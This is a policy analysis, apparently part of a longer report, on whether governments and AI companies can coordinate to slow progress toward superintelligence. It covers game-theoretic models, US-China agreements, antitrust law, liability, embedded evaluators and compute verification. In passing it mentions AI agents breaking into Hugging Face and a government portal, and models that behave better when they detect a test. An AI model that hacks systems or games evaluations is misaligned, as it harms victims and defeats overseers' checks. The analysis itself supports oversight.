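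Opposition to data centres could slow development more than any of these laws. Voters from both parties showed in the November midterm elections that they oppose unchecked construction, according to the NPR report *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (WGCU, 2026). Many communities object to the noise and pollution. Trump urged them to make the companies pay but not to "shut them off", and he announced penalties for companies that build data centres abroad. If he enforces the penalties while local opposition grows, American companies will struggle to add computing power, and a shortage of it could stop an intelligence explosion. This would be a clumsy form of restraint, though, because companies could respond by serving fewer customers and keeping their chips for research.

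### Why a government with a lead refuses to slow down

Trump also told reporters that the United States leads China by at least a year, and maybe a year and a half. If he is right, fear of China is a weak reason for refusing to slow down. If American companies worked at half speed for six months while Chinese companies continued at full speed, a twelve-month American lead would shrink to nine months. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a frontrunner with a large enough lead holds back even if the laggard races, because racing adds little to its chance of winning.

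Trump may not trust his own figure, which is higher than Anthropic's estimate of at least several months. He may also want the largest possible lead for its own sake. Or he may expect faster AI to bring economic gains now, whoever wins later. In Shenzhen, he called AI the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and said it was "unleashing extraordinary prosperity and growth", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Early gains make restraint harder to sustain in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, and would give a government reason to go fast even without a rival.

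His description of the danger fits this explanation. He told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". A president with that view would put a low value on C, the harm from losing control, and would see little to gain from slowing down even if China agreed to do the same.

"Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said on 20 November, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Taken literally, this means the winner's advantage could not be larger. A government that believed this would be very unlikely to sell its rival advanced chips, yet the United States still lets China buy Nvidia's H200 under licence. Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, but he warned that China would make its own if it couldn't buy them. He was weighing American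 sales as well as American security, as he would in an ordinary contest over an important industry. His cabinet also disagrees about how much is at stake. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured selling chips to China, while Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, is more hawkish.

The best evidence against an American trust dilemma is Trump's remark in September: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A government that would hold back if China did needs some way to see what China is doing, and China would expect the same access in return. Trump may have meant only that he would not share technology, and a government can refuse to do that while still accepting inspections. But so far he has not publicly offered to slow down on any terms.

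### What China's conduct suggests

Xi talks about control more than Trump does. In the summer, he said that AI should be "always under human control" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah. He repeated the point about human control to Trump in Shenzhen, according to *Xi meets Trump in China's Shenzhen* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua in People's Daily. He did not mention speed in either remark. At the same summit, Xi called AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged other countries to use AI more widely, as Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports. So both leaders want faster adoption, and Xi also says the state should supervise it.

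Much like the American state laws, China's domestic rules on generative AI do not cover the internal research from which an intelligence explosion would start. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have been responsible for what it produces, and many must pass a security assessment before release. These requirements can delay a chatbot, but they exempt systems that a company develops and does not offer to the public.

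The clearest evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes from companies. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that human-level AI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence, with a final stage in which AI would improve itself. Alibaba had announced plans to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Anthropic alone has since promised to spend about 17 times as much, though perhaps over a longer period. Wu's ambition also does not show that the Chinese government shares it. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for the use of AI agents and devices, 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but none for superintelligence.

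China's chip purchases are stronger evidence because they involve a sacrifice. Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, and that it was probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A country that expected superintelligence to decide everything within two or three years would buy every advanced chip it could get. China instead seems willing to go more slowly now to depend less on the United States later, which makes sense if its leaders expect a contest that lasts decades. However, Bessent had an interest in playing down the sales, and Chinese companies may need fewer H200s because they rent or smuggle other chips.

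China might still reject a slowdown. It is behind, so it has good reason to be suspicious of one, and its position on nuclear weapons suggests how it might respond. On 19 November, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Global Times, a state newspaper, then argued that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two countries'. An agreement that slowed every country's AI by the same proportion would raise a similar objection, since China would stay behind for longer. A moratorium on superintelligence would treat China better in this respect, because it could continue until it reached the same limit as everyone else.

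China's interest in cooperation may also have little to do with fear of losing control of AI. On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks China badly needs to stop US controls from escalating and so wants to keep Trump friendly. Talking about AI safety helps with that and requires China to give up almost nothing.

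China therefore looks more like a cautious country trailing in a long competition than one racing to build superintelligence. This weakens the claim that the United States must race because China is already racing. But a shortage of chips could make an eager country look patient, so China's current conduct is weak evidence of what it would do if it could catch up.

### What the two governments agreed

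In September, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but did not adopt it.

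The announcement left out most of what the channel would need to work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it gave no start date, no definition of an incident and no list of what each side would share. Both governments expected another exchange by the end of November. Nine days before the meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Discussing testing would have helped restraint most, because governments that measure danger the same way are more likely to agree on when to stop.

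The table compares what each side has made public since then:

| | American account | Chinese account | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of models | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | Not in Xinhua's report of the meeting | Any published result |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | A public definition of an incident |
| Human control | No major military operation without a person involved | AI must always remain under human control | A written text and a way to monitor it |
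| Guardrails | "Joint guardrails" | More communication and coordination on security risks | Their content and a date |

The military understanding is the most specific result, but it rests on Bessent's description. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he gave it on American television on 20 November, and no written statement from the talks includes it. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" but then spoke only of "major" operations, which could leave a great deal to machines. The narrower version has a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. China's army wants to use AI to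 make decisions faster than its opponents, says Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, so the understanding could soon become inconvenient.

Trump announced the guardrails on the same day. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said, adding that he and Xi would set some limits together. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, he told NBC that guardrails were a good thing "at least on a minimal basis", but when the interviewer asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions. In September, he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. What he says has changed, and policy could change too when he and Xi meet again in Miami in December.

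But all four items would also make sense for two governments intent on racing as hard as they could, because neither wants a malfunction to start a war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for two decades. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of economics quoted by Global Times, thinks the United States wants both countries to manage the risks while it keeps its technological lead. If so, the agreements are consistent with either dilemma, and they would be evidence of a trust dilemma only if one side gave up some speed or let the other check something.

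A hotline would also be too slow for some of the accidents that matter most, because a government can warn its rival only about what it already knows. OpenAI took days to announce that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and weeks to disclose that it had restarted training. For a hotline to help during an intelligence explosion, each government would have to require its companies to report such events to it almost immediately.

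### States without a leading company

States that cannot win the AI race should have the clearest interest in restraint, and some of their leaders speak as if they do. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance of AI posed an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" for an international framework. However, Canada cannot make the American or Chinese companies follow one.

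The European Union comes closest to having such power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate them, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at the third quarter's rate. A fine that large can influence how a company sells its models. But the Commission's influence depends on the company wanting European customers, and it is much weaker over a system that the company uses only for its own research in California. A company close to an intelligence explosion might be willing to delay selling in Europe.

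Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models, but no frontier AI law requires companies to slow down if the tests go badly. Britain has instead moved closer to the American project. On 15 November, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and to strengthen trusted supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable. They include several of the states with the most leverage over AI, such as Japan, which makes essential chip equipment, and South Korea, which makes the memory that AI chips need.

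These states could have asked for safety conditions in return for their help, but the published outline of the declaration concerns security of supply. They may still be concerned about a loss of control. An ally that demanded a slowdown on its own would barely change the global risk, and it could lose access to American technology, as foreign users of Anthropic's newest models did for a few weeks in June. Allies that acted together would have more influence and less to fear. The allies are in much the same position as the companies that want a slowdown but will not go first, except that the allies are not competing in the race themselves.

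Trump's plan to keep American data centres at home would further weaken other countries. A country that hosts a large data centre can inspect it, tax it or threaten to cut its power. If the companies leave, the host loses that influence as well as the investment.

### Pressure from voters

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The range of political views is impressive, but Bannon, Rice and Mullen had all left government.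 Signing was much easier for them than it would be for an official who had to explain to the president why China might get ahead.

The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured the present course of fast development with little regulation. The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe, so it measures opposition to building superhuman AI now. Few people would say that a company should release something dangerous before proving it safe, but they might disagree about what counts as proof.

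Gallup asked about speed more directly in a spring 2025 survey of more than 3,000 American adults. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. This is better evidence of support for restraint because the question mentioned slower development. But it did not specify how much slower, and it combined safety with data security, which most people want anyway. Neither result shows what voters would choose if China did not slow down. In a trust dilemma, a sensible voter could support a joint slowdown but oppose one by the United States alone.

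Both surveys also predate the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, so concern may have grown since. That concern matters to a government only if voters care enough to punish it. The midterm elections suggest they might do so over data centres, which they can see and hear. There is much less evidence that they would do so over recursive self-improvement.

Congress may give them a way to try. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January, according to HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*, which reprints a CNN report. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, but she is one member, and Trump could veto a bill. Democrats have also called for tighter controls on technology exports since Nvidia's chief executive lost his job over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. The new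 Congress could therefore become tougher on both American companies and China, which would make a slowdown at home more likely and an agreement with China harder to reach.

### Are leaders more worried than they were?

Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, polls and new government institutes as evidence that the perceived cost is rising. The warnings and polls reflect only the views of experts and voters. The institutes would be evidence about leaders, but in 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names suggest that both governments had become less interested in loss of control, or at least in being associated with it.

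In 2026, leaders began to sound more worried. Trump went from refusing to slow AI down to promising guardrails in less than two months, and Bessent said that the need for risk management would grow as AI advanced. That summer's incidents probably contributed, since OpenAI's agents had hacked an Australian government portal as well as private companies. After growing technology outages in the United States, Trump replaced the White House's cyber director. These reactions required much less sacrifice than delaying a training run would, and no leader has yet accepted slower growth to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

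What leaders fear also matters. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. In terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, fear of what a rival will do with AI raises the winner's advantage, W, while fear that nobody will control AI raises C. The two fears have opposite effects on restraint, and the same incident can increase both.

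With the model's earlier settings, two equal rivals are in a trust dilemma if W is 0.7 and C is 1, and each would hold back if it trusted the other enough. A series of cyberattacks might then convince both governments that defeat would be total, raising W to 1, and that control is harder than they thought, raising C to 1.4. They would be more afraid of losing control than before, but they would now be in a prisoner's dilemma, because with W at 1 equal rivals race whenever C is below 1.59. An incident is therefore more likely to lead to restraint if both governments see it as a failure of control, as they might when a company's own agents escape, than if either sees it as an attack by the other.

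## Changing the payoffs so that restraint pays

A company may want to slow down but not dare to, because it can't see what its rivals are doing or because agreeing with them to do so might be illegal. Another company may not want to slow down, because most of the harm it risks would fall on other people. States mainly fear being left behind. No single measure removes all these obstacles, and some measures work only if others are already in place.

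### Two sets of proposals

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps, which can overlap. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators ongoing access so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI may advance unchecked. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

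His November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Michael Parekh (2026), in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, describes its five principles:

1. Risk assessment: a company would assess every frontier model when it starts to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or third parties they license, would test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
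3. Embedded evaluators: outsiders with employee-like access would check that safety practices work as the company describes, much as examiners do inside banks.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Pacing the frontier: a qualified agency would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safety and security.

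Parekh points out that the power to block training, combined with the capability thresholds, comes close to a licence to train. Parts of the plan date from June, when Amodei called for mandatory tests for four risks, including loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Some critics want much more, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

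The proposals of Chan and colleagues overlap with Amodei's plan but differ in what they would measure and limit:

| | Amodei | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Embedded evaluators | Embedded auditors |
| Reporting | Risk assessments and serious incidents | Extent of automation, pace of progress, research spending, and AI's part in high-stakes research decisions |
| Limit on speed | A wait between generations, and capability thresholds | A limit on the growth of capabilities |
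| Power to stop work | An agency can block training or release | Monitoring of high-stakes experiments, with an option to shut them down |
| Security | Must keep up with capability | Research in isolated environments, such as computers with no outside connection |
| Other countries | Coordination with China while keeping export controls | Agreements to pace progress, shared incident reports, and verification tools developed in advance |

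Amodei's wait needs only a calendar and a definition of a new model, but it does not limit how much better each model may be. Chan and colleagues' growth limit would restrain capability itself, which is what matters, but everyone would have to accept the same measure of it. Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics and a loss of control. Such plans would protect people whether or not anyone slows down, but would not give a company a reason to slow down.

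### Letting companies see each other

In the two-firm model, pacing can collapse if companies can hide their progress for long enough. An embedded evaluator could shorten that time by checking which models a company has trained and what it uses them for. The evaluator would need to tell rivals only that the company was keeping to its limit, not how its models work. A company that cheated would then gain a smaller head start, and one that held back would have less to fear. Amodei wrote that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

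For a company, the main drawback of admitting evaluators is the risk to its secrets, which is why evaluators have so far received less access than Anthropic and OpenAI promised. If the law required access, a company could no longer withdraw it when evaluators found something embarrassing, or gain an advantage by admitting nobody.

Mandatory reporting would be less burdensome. If companies reported their spending, the extent of automation and the pace of progress, a regulator could test whether the feedback loop was strong enough to sustain itself.

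However, companies would know which numbers the regulator was watching, and Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. The regulator could reduce gaming by defining the measures itself and having evaluators audit them. It would also have to publish at least whether each company complied, because rivals would still be guessing about one another if only the government read the reports.

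More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asks the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated research. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan argue for preparing now with measures that would do little harm if the danger proved overblown. Reporting on AI progress is a good example, because the government would learn how fast AI was improving even if it never needed to slow anyone down.

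### When agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Each company is free to slow down alone, but American antitrust law might forbid companies to agree to slow down together. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, a test called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning they consider no justification. These include agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause could look like one because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

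Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and could owe three times the damages if it lost. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

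The risk depends on the design. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that Felstead examines, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it. Other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Companies could set this up in several ways:

| | Antitrust risk | Would it hold? |
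|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Little | Only while pausing suits each company |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor | Easier to defend, though one company's failed test still stops another's work | Probably better, because the auditor can check compliance |
| The companies sign an agreement | Possibly illegal per se | Better still, if it includes penalties |
| Congress requires the pause | Largely gone | As long as the government enforces it |

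The table shows that the law conflicts with what companies need in order to restrain themselves. In a trust dilemma, they need firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, but a plaintiff would use these to prove that an agreement existed. This may help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have made matching public commitments about evaluators instead of signing a contract.

Doubt about the law can be enough to prevent cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 which kinds of safety coordination were allowed. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. The agencies could issue guidelines on when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. This would take little effort, but it would not stop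 states or private plaintiffs from suing. A law that required companies to stop at specified thresholds would solve most of the problem, because companies would be stopping to comply with the law and would not need an agreement with each other.

The leading companies could use a general exemption from antitrust law to raise prices or exclude competitors. Felstead therefore wants a narrow exemption for safety, with conditions that prevent it from covering ordinary collusion. An exemption that covered only agreements to limit training, and not agreements on prices or customers, would address part of this concern. Independent evaluators could also confirm that a real danger had triggered a pause in training.

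### Making companies bear more of the loss

Liability makes a company pay for some of the harm it causes. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable under existing law when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation, but he says liability is not enough by itself. Any company can pay only a limited amount, and what counts as "reasonable care" may depend on what other companies do. If they are all racing, a court might find that a company took reasonable care because its precautions were normal, even though they were far too weak.

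Compulsory insurance could make a company account for damage it couldn't pay for itself, but the company would still accept too much risk. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 trillion would accept up to a 5% risk of ruin for a gain of $50 billion. If it also had to insure against another $1 trillion of damage, at a premium that matched the risk, its limit would fall to 2.5%. With $9 trillion of cover, the limit would be 0.5%, still fifty times the 0.01% that suited society. An insurer would also need inside information about the company to set the right premium. Since insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, insurance is better suited to break-ins like the ones in 2026 than to a loss of control of superintelligence.

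If auditors can block training, they can act before harm happens, so nobody has to collect damages afterwards. Audits also reduce what a company gains by rushing, because it may not be able to sell or use the result. However, they cause delays, including for some models that would have been safe. Mowshowitz worries that required tests may not constrain the major companies, since they already test their models before release. A failed test must therefore have a consequence that the company cannot waive, and the testers need some way to deal with models that behave better when they detect a test.

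In September, Amodei considered limiting how much computing power companies may use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer. A cap on computing power would slow careful and careless companies equally, but inspectors could check compliance more easily. A regulator that doubted its tests might reasonably start with the cap.

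The speed limit on recursive self-improvement comes closest to targeting the feedback loop itself. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait between generations to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. If each generation needed the previous one's help, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four, however fast the AI worked. Ord's result implies that capability could still grow very fast, because each generation could add more than the last.

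The limit also has loopholes. While a new model waits, the company can use its previous model to develop the next one, so the wait delays the feedback without ending it. A company could improve a model in many small steps and claim that none of them made it "significantly more capable". If the law exempts safety research, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, companies could label much of their other work safety research, since making a model more reliable also makes it more useful. Embedded evaluators would have to police all three loopholes, and the capability thresholds would have to limit the size of each step.

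Penalties also depend on evaluators, who make violations more likely to be caught. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by skipping the wait. If the government had a 25% chance of catching it, only a fine above $40 billion would deter it. If evaluators raised that chance to 80%, a fine above $12.5 billion would be enough. A fine like the European Union's, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic, would not deter the company in this example even if it were certain to be caught. Blocking the new model would be a stronger penalty because it would remove the gain.

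A binding limit also changes a company's choice by making its rivals slow down. In the worked case of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader will slow down regardless of what its rival does only if the hazard is above 15% a year, but both firms are better off slowing down together if it is above 5%. Between 5% and 15%, profit-seeking companies should welcome a binding limit. Below 5%, the limit would make them hold back for other people's benefit, and they would probably lobby against it.

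The law would have to include every company near the frontier. The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, is fairly optimistic that a government could restrain the companies in its own country. States ordinarily solve coordination problems, and he thinks a company that risks killing everyone should have to justify its safety in at least as much detail as a nuclear power plant does. He thinks restraint between countries is much harder to achieve.

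### Checking on another country

Governments that agree to slow down would probably begin by monitoring computing power. Carlsmith notes that advanced chip production depends on a few companies, such as the Dutch machine maker ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and that the largest data centres are hard to hide because they are large and use so much power. Inspectors could count chips and visit data centres. Chips might eventually be built to report their location, connect only to approved machines, or produce proof of what kind of training they were used for.

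Such checks make cheating riskier for a state and trust less risky for its rival. They cost money and may expose secrets. Their biggest weakness is that better algorithms can replace computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If the leaders stop and a hidden project has a fraction f of their computing power, it catches up after

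time = halving time × log₂(1/f)

| Computing power of the hidden project | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the leaders' | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% of the leaders' | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

A pause might slow progress in algorithms, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though automated research could instead speed that progress up. Even so, the table supports Carlsmith's view that a large coalition could be reasonably confident in a pause of a few years, but not one of several decades. It also shows why inspectors should look hard for small sites, since reducing the computing power that could escape notice from 10% to 1% would double the time before a hidden project caught up. The agreement could also lower its limits on computing power every year as algorithms improve.

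The history of biological weapons shows the danger of relying on promises. The Soviet Union signed a convention banning them and then ran a huge secret programme for years, because the convention had no effective means of verification. A ban on algorithms research would be at least as hard to verify. A government could search laboratories at home but could hardly search those in a rival country, and Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to catch every secret project would itself be frightening.

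Rivals that pause would also struggle to agree on when to resume. Inside one country, a company can show its secrets to a neutral regulator, which then approves the next model. In an international body, the United States would expect Chinese members to pass its secrets home, and China would expect the same of the Americans. The leaked methods could then speed up hidden projects and shorten the pause. The countries could share their methods openly, though the leader would lose much of its advantage. They could instead rely on a new form of AI-assisted checking that reveals only whether a model passed. They could also agree to a complete stop with no procedure for resuming, but fewer governments would be likely to sign.

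### Agreements that leave nobody far behind

Carlsmith gives an example of what a good agreement would have to offer. A country thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if it rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. It values extinction at 0 and a safe world that it leads at 1. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 to the country, and holding back is worth 0.9 times the value it places on a safe world that neither country dominates. The country therefore holds back if it values that shared world at more than about 0.56. If it values the shared world halfway between a safe world that it leads and a safe world led by its rival, it holds back as long as it values the rival-led world at more than about 0.11.

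Sharing the benefits of AI would make such an agreement more attractive by reducing the winner's advantage. If that advantage fell from 1 to 0.5 in Roussel and colleagues' model, equal rivals would stop racing against a restrained opponent at a C of about 0.3 instead of 1.59. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise to share. Countries could reduce this problem by sharing benefits before anyone has won, for example by giving each other access to new medicines and useful AI systems.

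An offer to share the benefits of AI is more believable if it is made while both sides can still retaliate. Carlsmith quotes an earlier proposal by Amodei for a coalition of democracies that would seek military superiority through AI and offer its benefits to countries that supported it. Aschenbrenner would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits once the United States was clearly going to win. China would then have to trust a country that no longer needed its cooperation. It would also have spent years watching the American advantage grow, with strong reason to race or prepare sabotage.

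Companies could also lower the stakes for one another. In its charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. But OpenAI could easily decide that no rival qualified.

A treaty that stops everyone from advancing AI would go further. Carlsmith discusses a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for an international agreement to halt AI progress, designed for a case where the United States and China both join willingly. Such a moratorium avoids the question of who leads during the pause, but it leaves each state strongly tempted to cheat.

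Penalties can deter cheating if inspectors catch enough of it. In the earlier example of a complete halt, with a 15% chance of losing control, suppose a state values the present halfway between a safe defeat and a safe win. If C is 1, keeping the treaty is worth 0.5 and breaking it successfully is worth 0.7. If inspectors stop half of all breaches, the penalty must be at least 0.2, or a fifth of the difference between a safe win and a safe defeat. If they stop 80%, a penalty of 0.05 is enough.

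Somebody must also be willing to impose the penalty. Trade sanctions might be enough against a small state. Carlsmith expects that an agreement might need to be backed by the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes to restrain the United States or China, and suggests that countries could deliberately build approved data centres where rivals could destroy them if the agreement collapsed. Such threats would rely on the same fear of sabotage that might deter a race and carry the same risk of escalation, but inspections should make a mistaken attack less likely.

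### Objections to slowing down

Outsiders can catch up even if every member of an agreement keeps its word. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Suppose a 60-day wait lengthened each American generation from three months to five, while Chinese companies continued at full speed. A six-month American lead would last 15 months, and a 12-month lead would last two and a half years. That is a useful amount of time, but Amodei wants to extend it with tighter export controls, which might make China less willing to join. A domestic law could instead tighten its limits if China reciprocated and relax them if an outsider came too close, though the least careful country would then have some influence over everyone's safety.

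AI progress could also jump suddenly when a pause ends. If the stock of chips doubled every year during a two-year pause, companies could use four times as much computing power when it ended as when it began. They would also have saved-up ideas, and Carlsmith worries that the sudden progress could hurt a society that had not adapted to it. He proposes continuing the limits at every new level of capability, with a fresh decision about safety before each step, rather than planning for a single pause followed by a return to racing. An agreement could also restrict how quickly companies return to full computing power, or limit chip production while it lasts.

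Others object that delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If safe superintelligence removed both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least about 0.1 percentage points, counting humanity's whole future, or about 1 percentage point, counting only people alive today.

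Carlsmith thinks that the first few years of a slowdown would easily meet this standard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people alive today, concludes that at most a few years' delay would usually be worthwhile. They disagree less than it seems, because both make the answer depend on how quickly waiting reduces the risk. Even a 99% chance of catastrophe would not justify waiting if researchers learned nothing in the meantime. An agreement to slow down therefore needs a plan for using the time, and requiring absolute proof of safety before lifting it could do more harm than good. The agreement can also exempt narrow AI for medicine or science to preserve some of the benefits.

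Carlsmith is most troubled by the objection that restraint could give somebody too much power. He is less concerned about domestic regulation, because an agency can approve AI systems without owning them, as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. But no neutral regulator exists between countries, so restraint might push governments towards one shared AI project or one dominant military power, either of which could abuse its position.

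Governments could reduce this risk by dividing oversight among several bodies, publishing decisions and setting dates on which emergency powers expire. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a defined administrative process. The American government can already order models offline at short notice, so it has acquired arbitrary power even without a speed limit. Racing can also concentrate power in the company or state that wins. Supporters of an agreement should therefore have to show that it would leave power more widely spread than the race would. A treaty enforced by one dominant country might not do so.

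### Judging a proposed agreement

The following questions are in order, because passing a later test will not rescue an agreement that fails an early one.

1. Would each party rather hold back together than race alone? If not, the agreement needs penalties or shared benefits large enough to change that.
2. Does it limit the use of AI inside companies to improve AI, or only sales and public releases?
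3. May the parties lawfully make and enforce it?
4. How large a lead could a cheat gain before the others noticed?
5. Who would impose the penalty for a breach, and would they still be willing to do it against the strongest party?
6. Who is outside the agreement, and how long would they need to catch up?
7. Who decides when development may resume, and can they judge its safety without leaking secrets?
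8. Would the parties still keep to the agreement after a change of government, a fall in revenue or an unexpected breakthrough?
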